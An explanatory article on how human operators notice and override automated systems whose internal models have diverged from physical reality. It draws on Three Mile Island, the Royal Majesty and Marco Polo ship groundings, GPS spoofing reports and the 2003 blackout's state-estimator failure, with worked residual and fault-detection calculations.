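# How human operators detect and override automation that has lost touch with physical reality

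## How a model, its measurements and its operator fit together

Ships, power grids, aircraft, refineries and hospitals rely on computers that estimate what is happening in the physical world from a limited number of measurements. The computers act on these estimates or display them to a person who does. Sometimes an estimate is wrong, and the person in charge has to notice and take over, often with little time. Control engineers approach this problem by comparing computed values with measured ones. Psychologists and human-factors researchers study why competent people miss the error or respond to it wrongly. Both groups use a 1979 accident as a standard case, and its course depended heavily on the position of one valve.

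### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The water that cools the reactor core heated up and expanded. When its pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, a relief valve opened to let some of it out, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close again, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of what the cooling system could hold.

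A light on the control panel showed whether electric power was being sent to open the valve, but not the valve's actual position. When the light showed that the power was off, the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open in an incident about a year before.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its short account of the accident, writes that control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. But the light showed only the command sent to the valve, and the crew inferred the valve's position from it. The computer model of the accident in Mordecai and Dori's *Minding the Cyber-Physical Gap* (2017) has separate entries for the valve, its indicator and the crew's belief about the valve's status, and that belief can be wrong even when the indicator is right. Their simulation wrongly has the indicator read "open"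 and the crew misjudge it. A crew that misreads a good indicator needs a better display or better training, but if the indicator measures the wrong quantity, the crew needs a different sensor. Mordecai and Dori suggest monitoring the water that flowed out through the valve.

The crew was also wrong about how much water the reactor held. No sensor measured the level in the core directly, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That normally works, but steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water into the pressurizer, so its level rose while the system as a whole was emptying. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Roughly two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one down and cut the flow of the other to less than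 100 gallons a minute because he believed the system was about to overfill. The automation was right to add water, and his intervention made the accident much worse.

In this case, the valve was open and the water supply was shrinking, but the operators believed that the valve was closed and that there was too much water. Their information came from the instruments and whatever the control system computed from them. A model, in this context, is an automated system's internal account of the world, such as a calculated position, an estimated state of a power grid, or a predicted risk. The model diverges when that account differs from physical reality. An operator can hold a false belief because the model has diverged or because they have misread a correct model, and the panel alone may not show which has happened.

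### The control loop

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a tutorial on a hazard analysis method, describes the basic control loop. A controller sends control actions to a physical process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback and other information to form a "process model", which Thomas describes as beliefs, and chooses its next action based on that model. The controller may be a machine or a person. Most systems that concern operators contain both, one above the other in the control hierarchy.

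A water tank with an automatic pump is a simple example. A pressure gauge at the bottom is the sensor. Software converts the pressure into a depth, say 4 meters, and this figure is the model. The automation starts the pump whenever the modeled depth falls below 3 meters. A display shows the depth to an operator, who can also start the pump by hand.

Suppose the gauge sticks while the tank drains. The software keeps computing 4 meters, the pump stays off, and the display looks normal. Watching the screen more carefully would not help the operator, because the screen and the automation depend on the same gauge. The operator needs an independent measurement, which is a reading that does not share the sensor, data or assumptions of the model it is used to check. A glass tube on the side of the tank would provide one.

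### Residuals and thresholds

Software can make part of this comparison itself. If the tank has flow meters on its pipes, a program can predict the depth from how much water has gone in and out, and then check the gauge against the prediction. The difference is the residual:

r = y − h(x)

Here y is the measurement, x is the state of the world according to the model, and h converts that state into the reading the sensor should give. For a modeled depth of 4 meters, h gives a pressure of about 39 kilopascals. If the gauge reads 33, the residual y − h(x) is −6 kilopascals, which means the gauge indicates about 60 centimeters less water than the model does. The gauge or a flow meter may be faulty, or the tank may have a leak that the model leaves out.

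A residual is almost never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) treats each measurement as a function of the state plus a random error, usually assumed to be Gaussian with a mean of zero. The program therefore raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold in either direction. *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) notes that a threshold set too high may miss faults, while one set too low causes false alarms.

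When the noise is Gaussian, a healthy sensor sets off a false alarm in 4.6% of tests with the threshold at two standard deviations and in 0.3% with it at three, but the higher threshold also misses more faults. If a fault shifts the residual by three standard deviations, a single test catches it 84% of the time with the lower threshold and only 50% with the higher one.

Large installations need a much higher threshold. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of computing centers in space, considers 100,000 channels tested once a second, or 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit false alarms caused by chance alone to one every ten days, the threshold must be about 6.8 standard deviations. The same three-deviation fault would then trip the alarm about once in 13,000 tests, or after nearly four hours on average. The study recommends layered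 checks instead of one threshold: hard limits for immediate danger, then rules that detect persistence or a rate of change, then comparisons across several channels. Power-grid control rooms apply a related statistical test to many residuals at once.

*Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked such a method on a simulated floating wind farm of seven turbines. The injected faults froze signals at their last value, added a constant offset, made them drift steadily or multiplied them by a wrong factor. The detector used a deliberately simple model of the turbine and was designed to limit false alarms. Its false-alarm rate was about 0.08%, but it missed three of the nine faults. Because the faults were simulated and lasted 10 to 50 seconds, this miss rate should not be applied to other equipment. On any equipment, though, reducing false alarms is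 likely to mean missing more faults.

Drift, a divergence that grows gradually, is especially hard to detect because many estimation programs move the model part of the way toward each new reading. This is sensible when the readings are good, but it means a drifting gauge can pull the model along with it. Suppose the depth of the tank is constant, the gauge drifts upward by 1 millimeter a minute, and every minute the program corrects its estimate by a fifth of the residual, the difference between the reading and the estimate. The residual grows until the correction equals the drift, which happens at 5 millimeters, and then stays constant. After ten hours the gauge is off by 600 millimeters and the model by 595, yet an alarm set to a residual of 10 millimeters would never sound. Only an independent measurement will show the error.

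### How many sensors a check needs

An operator with one depth sensor will reject a reading of minus 2 meters, but cannot tell from that sensor alone whether a reading of 4 meters is wrong. If two sensors disagree, the operator knows something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. With three, the operator can usually trust the two that agree. A common method is to use the middle value, so gauges reading 4.0, 4.1 and 2.6 meters give a depth of 4.0 meters.

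Voting among sensors helps only if they do not fail together. Three gauges on one pipe will all be wrong when the pipe freezes, and a technician who calibrates all three against the same faulty instrument will give them the same error. A model's prediction can replace a missing sensor (engineers call this analytical redundancy), but not if the model takes its data from one of the sensors being checked. A sensor's location can also make it unsuitable as a check. Martín Gómez and colleagues chose not to treat the wind gauges on their turbines as an independent, fault-free reference, because the rotor disturbs the air before it reaches them.

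At Three Mile Island the crew did have measurements that were independent of the panel light. The temperature in the drain pipe behind the relief valve reached 285°F, above the 200°F that an emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. Eleven minutes after the first pump stopped, an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building. Pressure in the cooling system was falling while the pressurizer level rose, a combination that George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, had never seen.

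The relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly, so the crew was used to the pipe running close to 200°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the rest of the heat to what was left over from the valve's brief opening. The operators had in effect changed h(x) by expecting a hot pipe even with the valve closed, so the residual disappeared.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats human monitoring as signal detection too. An overseer accumulates cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. This threshold depends on the overseer's prior beliefs, experience and the expected consequences of a mistake. It is therefore harder to inspect than a program's threshold, and it can change without anyone deciding to change it.

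### What the operator can do

Gaube and colleagues argue that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to recognize when action is needed and the control to carry it out. An operator's understanding and control depend partly on their role. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, like a pharmacist who signs off every dose that a dispensing machine proposes. A human on the loop watches and may intervene, like an attendant who oversees a row of self-checkout tills. The crew at Three Mile Island was on the loop for the emergency pumps, which started without the crew's approval.

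In an override, a person or a separate safety system stops or replaces the automation's output. For example, a driver overrides cruise control by braking, which cancels it. The fallback is the simpler mode of control that takes over afterward, in this case the driver's foot on the accelerator. How well an override works depends on the fallback. A driver who has not noticed that the cruise control is off will slow down on the next hill.

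Two further terms describe what goes wrong on the human side. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. An operator who used to compare the tank's display with the glass tube every hour, but stopped after a year without faults, has become complacent. Experimenters have produced the same effect in the laboratory. Automation bias means relying on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of weighing other evidence. An example is a driver who changes lanes without looking over a shoulder because the blind-spot warning hasn't lit up. The terms overlap, and after an accident it may be impossible to say which applies. Neither fits the crew at Three Mile Island especially well, since they readily overrode the emergency pumps.

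### The four steps of a rescue

To recover from a divergence, someone has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and then do it. IDHEAS-G, the NRC's general method for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task, uses nearly the same division. It covers detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, plus a fifth function for coordination between teams. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop for overseeing AI systems, in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

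Each step takes time, and the sum has to fit into the time before the damage is done. IDHEAS-G keeps this apart from the other ways of failing. It calculates one probability, Pt, from the uncertainty in the time available and the time required, and another, Pc, that people fail in one of the mental steps themselves. The overall chance of failure is

1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

If an operator has a 10% chance of running out of time and a 20% chance of making a mental error, the rescue fails 28% of the time. In this calculation, a faster alarm lowers only the first figure. In practice, the two are not fully separate. Hurry causes mistakes, so the NRC lists time pressure among the factors that make the mental steps less reliable.

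At Three Mile Island, diagnosis took up nearly all the time, although a backup valve that could stop the leak was available throughout. At about 6 a.m. Leland Rogers, the reactor manufacturer's representative at the plant, asked by telephone whether anyone had shut the valve, and the operators shut it at 6:22. Who prompted them remains uncertain. Frederick testified that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to do. If they shut it because they had no other ideas, they took the correct action without a diagnosis. Their later actions are at least consistent with this, because they did not turn the emergency pumps back up to replace the lost water until about 7:20. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered.

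## Two ships that followed a calculated position aground

At Three Mile Island, the crew worked out a water level that no sensor measured. Sailors out of sight of land have long done something similar with their own position, by dead reckoning. They start from a fix, which is a position established from something outside the ship, such as a landmark or a radio signal. To this they add the distance the ship has covered since, using its speed and heading. After a time t at speed v on heading θ, the ship should have moved

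v·t·cos θ to the north and v·t·sin θ to the east

After an hour at 14 knots (nautical miles per hour) on a heading of 336°, a ship will be 12.8 nautical miles north and 5.7 nautical miles west of its starting point. A nautical mile is 1,852 meters.

Dead reckoning can miss sideways motion, because wind and current can push a ship off its line while the compass still reads 336° and its speed through the water is still 14 knots. A sideways push of u knots adds an error of u × t nautical miles after t hours. The error grows until the next fix and can't be detected from the calculation itself. When navigation computers lose satellite signals, they fall back on dead reckoning, so the ship's symbol keeps moving smoothly across the chart.

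### The Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9, 1995. At about 12:30 the navigator compared its GPS position with one from Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and the two agreed to within about a mile. According to *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the GPS antenna cable had separated enough to cut the signal about 52 minutes after departure. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and then disappeared for good. At 22:25 the next day the ship, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

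When the GPS receiver lost the satellites, it switched to dead reckoning from the ship's gyrocompass and speed log. It chirped for one second, showed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters on its screen, marked the positions it was sending to the autopilot as invalid, and closed a switch that would have sounded a loud external alarm if the installer had connected one. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, so the officers probably could not hear the chirp. They went there every hour to copy down the coordinates and knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but all testified that they had not seen the letters.

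The autopilot missed the change because its maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to read the GPS receiver's "invalid" mark. The main display therefore went from measured to calculated positions without any visible change. Raytheon, which made the receiver, relied on that mark to warn other equipment because the industry standard for messages between marine instruments had no mode code for a GPS receiver that was dead reckoning. The receiver identified itself as a GPS in either mode. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop sending, or repeat the same position. The NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the mark.

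### Why the position alarm stayed silent

The autopilot did have a cross-check, which ran continuously:

1. It took the last position it had accepted and added the ship's movement since then, using the gyrocompass and the speed log.
2. It compared the result with the position from the GPS receiver.
3. If the two were within 200 meters of each other, it accepted the receiver's position, corrected the course, and started its next calculation from there.
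4. If they were farther apart, it sounded a loud alarm and put a warning on the displays.

While the satellites were in use, this check compared a calculated position with a measured one. After the cable failed, the receiver also calculated its position by dead reckoning from the same compass and log, so both positions left out the wind. In the notation of residuals, y had become a second copy of h(x), and y − h(x) stayed close to zero wherever the ship went. By the time of the grounding, the real error was about 31 kilometers, more than 150 times the alarm limit, but the alarm would not have sounded even if the officers had set the limit to 10 meters.

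A second alarm, with the same 200-meter limit, compared the receiver's position with the planned track. It also could not detect the error, because the autopilot was steering to keep the calculated position on that track.

The crew had some reason to trust the position alarm. Earlier GPS trouble on this ship had usually been intermittent. The position jumped, the radar map jumped with it, and the alarm went off. The officers called this "chopping", and it taught them to expect a sound when GPS data was bad, but a complete loss of signal produced none. The NTSB compares their habit to what the researchers Wiener and Curry called primary/backup inversion in 1980, in which people stop reading the main indicator (here the letters on the receiver) and rely on the backup alarm instead.

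The attempt to fix the chopping may have contributed to the accident. In February 1995 the company had moved the antenna to give it a clearer view of the sky, and the cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it. Investigators could not establish what had pulled the cable apart.

### Half a knot of drift

The ship sailed for about 33.5 hours after the first loss of signal, so the unseen drift was

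17 miles ÷ 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 knots

The drift averaged about a quarter of a meter per second, much slower than a walk. The wind averaged 16 knots from the east-northeast over the last day, and the NTSB estimated that it could produce a current of 0.32 knots. Over 33.5 hours, that current alone would account for nearly 11 of the 17 miles. Wind against the ship's tall sides could have caused much of the rest. Over a voyage of about 600 miles, the actual and displayed tracks were less than two degrees apart.

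The ship drifted west-southwest, almost at right angles to its course of 336°, so it was neither early nor late. At 18:45 the chief officer was looking for a buoy called BA, which marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly. He told the master that the ship had passed the buoy, without mentioning that he had identified it only by radar.

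The target was probably a different buoy, AR, which marked a wreck. The NTSB calls the match probably coincidental. AR was 15 miles west-southwest of BA, on a bearing of 248°. If the drift was steady, it had carried the ship about 15 miles in the same direction by the time the target passed at 19:20. AR therefore appeared on radar almost exactly where the crew expected BA, and a check by radar alone seemed to confirm the false position.

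### The evidence that nobody used

There was plenty of other evidence aboard that did not depend on the GPS receiver, or that showed it was not working.

| Evidence | What it showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C receiver | The correct position at the grounding site, with no sign of a fault during the voyage | The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time, and the second officer considered Loran-C a backup for when GPS failed |
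| Depth alarm | Less than 3 meters of water under the keel, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding | The alarm was still at 0 meters, the setting for harbors |
| Bell log, an automatic record of engine settings, course and speed | Speed frozen at 12.7 knots and course flipping between 197° and 0°, from the afternoon of departure | The printer stood against the rear wall of the bridge |
| Lookouts | A yellow light, then high red lights on Nantucket that ships in the traffic lanes cannot generally see, then blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
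| Buoy BB, the next in the traffic lanes | It never appeared | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Radio call from a fishing boat at 20:42 | A cruise ship's position, about 16 miles west of the traffic lanes | Nobody on the bridge acted on it |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, with Loran-C to the southeast. But by then the real error should have been around 14 miles, to the west-southwest. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been making deliberate comparisons. They did plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots would match the screen even if the GPS was wrong.

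The second officer later said he had reported a buoy without seeing it because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought that perhaps the radar had missed it. Radars do miss buoys, so this explanation was plausible on its own, but he seems to have considered each piece of evidence separately.

Some made-up numbers show the effect of explaining away each warning separately. Suppose an officer starts out thinking the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the display is right. A missing buoy, strange red lights and white water ahead are each 20 times as likely if the display is wrong. The odds should fall to 50 to 1 after the first and 2.5 to 1 after the second, and after the third they should be 8 to 1 that the display is wrong. An officer who explains away each event and goes back to 1,000 to 1 never gets below 50 to 1, however many warnings arrive. Even the investigators accepted similar reasoning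 about the fishing boat's call. They thought it reasonable for the second officer not to respond, partly because the position in the call was so far from where he believed the ship to be. They also noted that the call conveyed no urgency and was mixed with conversation in Portuguese.

The master repeatedly asked about the buoys, a sensible way to check the display against the outside world, but he depended on his officers for the answers. He discovered that the displayed position was wrong only after the ship sheered unexpectedly at about 22:20. He ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar on its 12-mile range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using the other radar on its 6-mile range. The master ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could turn the wheel.

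### The Marco Polo

On the night of October 21–22, 2023, the ferry Marco Polo was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn, in southern Sweden, with 75 people aboard. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) traces the loss of position to a software fault. One second before 02:00 local time (midnight UTC), the date in one of the ship's two GPS receivers jumped back to March 5, 2004, and the chart display and both radars rejected its signal. A software update would have prevented this, but the manuals did not mention that one was needed, and neither the crew nor the company knew.

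This time, alarms sounded repeatedly on several instruments for about ten minutes. At 02:00 the second officer also handed over the watch to the third officer, who had never sailed this route. The second officer knew that one receiver had lost its position and saw that the other was working. He assumed that his colleague understood this and knew what to do, and he left the bridge a few minutes later. The lookout told the third officer that one of the radars had no position. The third officer saw nothing wrong on the screens he was using and decided that the problem was limited to that radar. The crew acknowledged every alarm but took no further action.

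The second receiver worked all night, but nobody turned the switch at the chart table that would have connected it to the chart display. The receiver was connected to the ship's AIS, a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity and position, so the Marco Polo sent its correct position to other ships and to the shore while its own officers looked at a wrong one.

The chart display had switched to dead reckoning and was applying an old estimate of drift. It showed the ship drifting two degrees to the right when it was drifting two to three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees moves a ship 1.2 to 1.5 miles sideways every hour, more than twice the Royal Majesty's drift. The planned route left only 0.8 miles between the ship and the island of Hanö. At 05:05, in fog, the ferry passed on the wrong side of the island, through the sound between it and the mainland,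 and recordings from one radar show land on both sides.

At 05:13 the ship hit a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. Then it slid into deeper water and picked up speed again. The master came to the bridge and looked at the chart display, which showed the ship on its route. The engine room crew reported alarms from several tanks but did not tell the bridge that they suspected the ship had hit something. The master believed he was approaching the harbor channel and ordered a new heading, which took the ship toward another shoal. The ship hit that shoal at 05:24 and remained aground.

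Even then the crew did not realize what had happened. The engine room crew reported that the engines were working, but the ship did not move, so the master concluded that it had lost propulsion and was drifting. The display seemed to confirm this because it showed the ship drifting slowly east in deep water. An error in the display would have explained the vibrations, the tank alarms and the halt, but the crew looked for a separate cause for each.

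The master did not call the Swedish sea rescue center until 06:24. The operator looked up the ship's AIS track, said that the ship seemed to be on a shoal, and urged him to check his position. The master answered that the chart display showed 30 meters of water. He thought it was too deep to anchor.

At 06:49 the center called back and asked him to check the position on a paper chart. After doing so, he accepted that the display was wrong, 85 minutes after the second grounding. The first request had left him free to consult the faulty display, while the second told him to use something else. A paper chart does not reveal a wrong position by itself, since the Royal Majesty's officers had plotted false positions on paper all day. But the rescue center now had a position from outside the chart display, which it had looked up in two tracking systems and which came from the ferry's second receiver.

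Nobody was injured. A week later, bad weather moved the ship off the shoal and it grounded a third time, releasing more oil. Estimates of how much heavy fuel oil leaked in total range from 49 to 81 cubic meters, and some of the oil reached nature reserves along the coast.

### What changed in 28 years

Position-loss warnings had become much better between the two accidents. In 1995 the Royal Majesty's receiver chirped once, in another room. After that accident, the NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone acts to silence them. The Marco Polo's alarms came close to meeting that recommendation, and the crew silenced them. Afterward the chart display still had a small label for dead reckoning in its sidebar, and one radar showed the position in red with the words "Dead Reckoned" beneath it. The master looked at the chart after the first grounding but did not take in the label. A better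 alarm might well have prevented the 1995 accident, but the Marco Polo's crew in 2023 lacked a procedure for the minutes after the alarm, which the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority names as the cause.

Independent checks were, if anything, worse on the Marco Polo than on the Royal Majesty. The Marco Polo's crew had left the depth sounder off since departure, although it was on the departure checklist. They plotted no positions on paper, though the company required up-to-date paper charts as a backup to the single electronic one. The officers disagreed about whether paper or electronic charts were the main method of navigation. Training had changed little. The Royal Majesty's second officer had learned the system from colleagues in three weeks on the job. The Marco Polo's master and third officer had taken a general course ashore, but they learned their own chart display aboard from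 a three-page checklist, and nobody had offered them the manufacturer's 16-hour course.

AIS was an improvement because it let someone on shore see within minutes that the ship was aground, but only if they were looking. Traffic monitoring covers about 10% of Sweden's coast, and Hanö Bay is outside that area, so no one looked until the master called.

A person ashore can also explain a warning away. In May 2022, one of three GPS units on the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began sending out false positions in the Great Barrier Reef, probably because of an antenna fault. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) describes how a shore operator saw an unusual grounding alert for the ship and judged it to be an error. The pilot had brought his own portable navigation unit but had not set it up to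 be independent of the ship's sensors. The ship avoided grounding because he noticed that a sector light, whose color depends on the direction from which it is seen, was red. He turned away within 200 meters of a reef that ships normally pass at 1,500 meters. The light did not rely on a computer or satellite, and its color was hard to reconcile with the expected position.

After the Marco Polo accident, the company installed a second chart display and two new GPS receivers that switch over automatically when one fails. This deals with the fault of October 2023 but is much less useful when the satellite signals are false.

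### The MSC Antonia and false satellite signals

On May 10, 2025, the 304-meter container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in the Red Sea. Two companies that analyze ship movements, Windward and Pole Star Global, blamed GPS interference (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). A casualty report by a third, Lloyd's List Intelligence, came to a similar view, according to *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025). The ship's AIS track contained large jumps, including one that put it about 80 kilometers inland. The day before, a British naval reporting center for merchant ships had said that several vessels in the Red Sea were reporting hours of GPS interference.

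"Confirms" overstates this evidence. The jumps make it likely that the ship's receiver was picking up false signals, but they do not show what the officers saw on their displays, whether they were steering by the displayed position, or what else they checked. A ship's symbol that jumps into the desert should make an officer suspicious, so interference alone does not explain the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed the cause and that the source of the signals was unknown.

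There is better evidence that such interference is common. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), published by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, summarizes Georgia Institute of Technology research on AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels. The researchers found 31 areas of persistently abnormal GPS activity, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of large-scale spoofing. They detected activity in the Red Sea months before the MSC Antonia grounded there. Spoofing is therefore a plausible cause of the grounding, but these data do not establish what happened on the ship's bridge.

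Reports often confuse jamming with spoofing. A jammer drowns out the satellite signals with noise so that the receiver can no longer calculate a position, while a spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that make it calculate a wrong one. Pole Star's analyst, for example, spoke of "jamming" but described fake signals. Lost signals are easier to notice because the receiver can detect the loss, as the Royal Majesty's did, and can sound an alarm or mark its data as invalid. When a receiver accepts counterfeit signals, its software treats the fix as normal, so it gives no warning and does not switch to dead reckoning, even though dead reckoning might be more accurate.

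Both effects seem to have occurred together off California on January 29, 2026, when ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages for about an hour. Haley and Goward (2026) think the most likely source was a scheduled military GPS test, as they write in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*. One ship's AIS stopped transmitting for nearly an hour. Others kept transmitting, and a container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Haley and Goward consider continued false data more worrying than a loss of transmission.

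A speed of 100 knots is at least obviously wrong. The Royal Majesty's cross-check would have caught a jump like that, because it dead-reckoned the ship's position from compass and log, which are independent of a spoofed GPS. But it could have missed a gradual shift, because it restarted from each GPS position it accepted. If it ran once a minute, a false signal that moved the ship's apparent position at half a knot would produce a difference of only about 15 meters each time, far below the 200-meter limit. A second GPS receiver would probably agree with the first, since both antennas would pick up the same false signals.

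Radar ranges to land, depth soundings and the bearings of lights do not have this problem. A radio system with transmitters on land would not have it either. RNTF reports that the British government is pressing the International Maritime Organization to approve one such system, eLoran, for ships' navigation systems. eLoran is a modernized form of Loran-C, which gave the Royal Majesty's correct position in 1995.

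## The 2003 blackout and the grid model that stopped matching the grid

Power grid operators, like a ship's officers, rely on a calculation to fill the gaps between measurements. They need to know the voltage at thousands of points and the power on every line between them, while a ship's officers need to know only one position. On August 14, 2003, the grid calculation failed in one control room in the American Midwest while the alarms failed in another. Shortly after 4 p.m., lines and power plants began shutting down in a cascade that blacked out an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some places had no power for four days.

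The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began on lines around Cleveland and Akron owned by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the Midwest ISO (MISO), monitored the regional grid and was supposed to warn the utilities in it of problems. MISO lost its model of the grid, and FirstEnergy lost its alarms. The two failures were unrelated, but each organization could have made up for the other's.

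### What a state estimator does

A control room collects readings from its substations every few seconds to every few minutes through a system called SCADA, which also carries commands back to the equipment. The readings are noisy and incomplete, so a program called a state estimator finds the set of voltages that best fits them, then calculates the flow on every line, including lines without a meter. MISO normally ran its estimator every five minutes.

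A second program, contingency analysis, takes the estimate and simulates the loss of each important line or generator in turn. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines at once, so operators have to know in advance whether those lines can carry it. Engineers call a grid "N-1 secure" if it can lose any one element without overloading the rest. Contingency analysis can't run without an estimate of the grid's present state.

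The estimator chooses the state x that minimizes

J(x) = Σ (yᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

yᵢ − hᵢ(x) is the residual of meter i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that meter's error. J is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's variance, so more accurate meters have more influence. A meter with a typical error of 1 megawatt (MW) counts four times as much as one with an error of 2 MW.

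In a real grid, x consists of the size and phase angle of the voltage at each substation, and the flows depend on these in a nonlinear way. The program starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly by

Δx = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀR⁻¹ (y − h(x))

where H records how much each expected reading changes when the state changes, and R holds the meters' variances. Usually the corrections shrink to almost nothing after a few rounds. If they don't, the estimator has failed to solve.

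Suppose three meters measure the same flow and read 100, 102 and 130 MW, each with a standard deviation of 2 MW. Since the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is the average of their readings, 110.7 MW. The residuals are −10.7, −8.7 and 19.3 MW, and J is about 141.

A chi-square test shows whether that is too much. If the meters have only their usual random errors, J follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, here 3 − 1 = 2. J would then exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a value of 141 means something is wrong, though the test doesn't show what.

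To find the faulty reading, the program divides each residual by its expected standard deviation. For three equal meters this is 2 × √(2/3), or 1.63 MW, which is less than 2 because each reading pulls the average toward itself. The normalized residuals are 6.5, 5.3 and 11.8 in size, and the largest belongs to the meter reading 130. The program drops that meter and estimates again, getting 101 MW and a J of 0.5, well under the limit of 3.84 for one degree of freedom.

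This works because the other two meters agree, as in a vote among sensors. With only the meters reading 100 and 130, J would still be far over the limit, but both normalized residuals would be 10.6, so operators couldn't tell from them which meter was wrong.

### A wrong line status looks like a bad meter

The function h contains a map of the grid, including which lines are in service. If the map is wrong, accurate meter readings produce large residuals.

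Suppose two identical lines run side by side between two substations and together carry 200 MW. One trips (its circuit breakers disconnect it), so the other now carries all 200 MW, but the model still has both in service and assigns 100 MW to each. Three accurate meters show 200 MW leaving the first substation, 200 MW arriving at the second, and 200 MW flowing on the surviving line.

No equal split between the lines can match all three readings. With the same 2 MW standard deviation as before, the best fit puts 111 MW on each line, and J is about 2,200. The meter on the surviving line has the largest normalized residual, about 47. If the program drops that meter, it loses the only reading that showed the problem. The other two readings fit perfectly with 100 MW on each line, and J falls to zero. The operator then sees half the real flow on the surviving line and no sign of an error.

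A large J can thus result from a faulty meter or an error in the grid model, and the residuals alone may suggest the wrong cause. Someone has to find out whether the line is in service by checking the position of its breakers or asking the company that owns it.

### MISO's afternoon without an estimate

MISO had this problem twice on August 14. At about 12:15 its estimator produced a solution with a mismatch too large to accept. An analyst traced the mismatch to a 230-kilovolt line in Indiana, Bloomington–Denois Creek, that was out of service. The line's status was not yet linked automatically to the estimator, so the model still showed it as connected. The analyst corrected the status and had a good estimate by 13:00 and a good contingency analysis by 13:07.

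While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Around 14:40 someone noticed, and MISO turned it back on, but the estimator failed to solve. At 14:02 a second line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped. It was in the area of another coordinator, PJM, and its status was not linked to MISO's estimator either.

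At 15:09 a system engineer told the MISO operator that the Stuart–Atlanta line seemed to be the problem. The engineer was right, but the operator replied that the line was in service. For the next 20 minutes the engineer tried to make the estimator solve with the line connected, until the operator phoned PJM to check. With the line removed from the model, the estimator solved, and the contingency analysis followed at 15:41. Calling PJM at 15:09 would have avoided most of the delay.

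The Task Force counts the tools as effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, or 3 hours and 49 minutes. The grid operators' own standards body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (now Corporation), puts the recovery later. According to its *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the contingency analysis did not work properly in automatic mode again until after the blackout. Either way, the last good result before the crisis was from 13:07, before the key events. Eastlake 5, a generator near Cleveland, shut down at 13:31, and FirstEnergy lost its first major line, Harding–Chamberlin, at 15:05.

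The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on the flows around Cleveland. The Task Force found that it mattered to the blackout only because it disabled the estimator. Because of an error about this one line, MISO lost its view of all the others.

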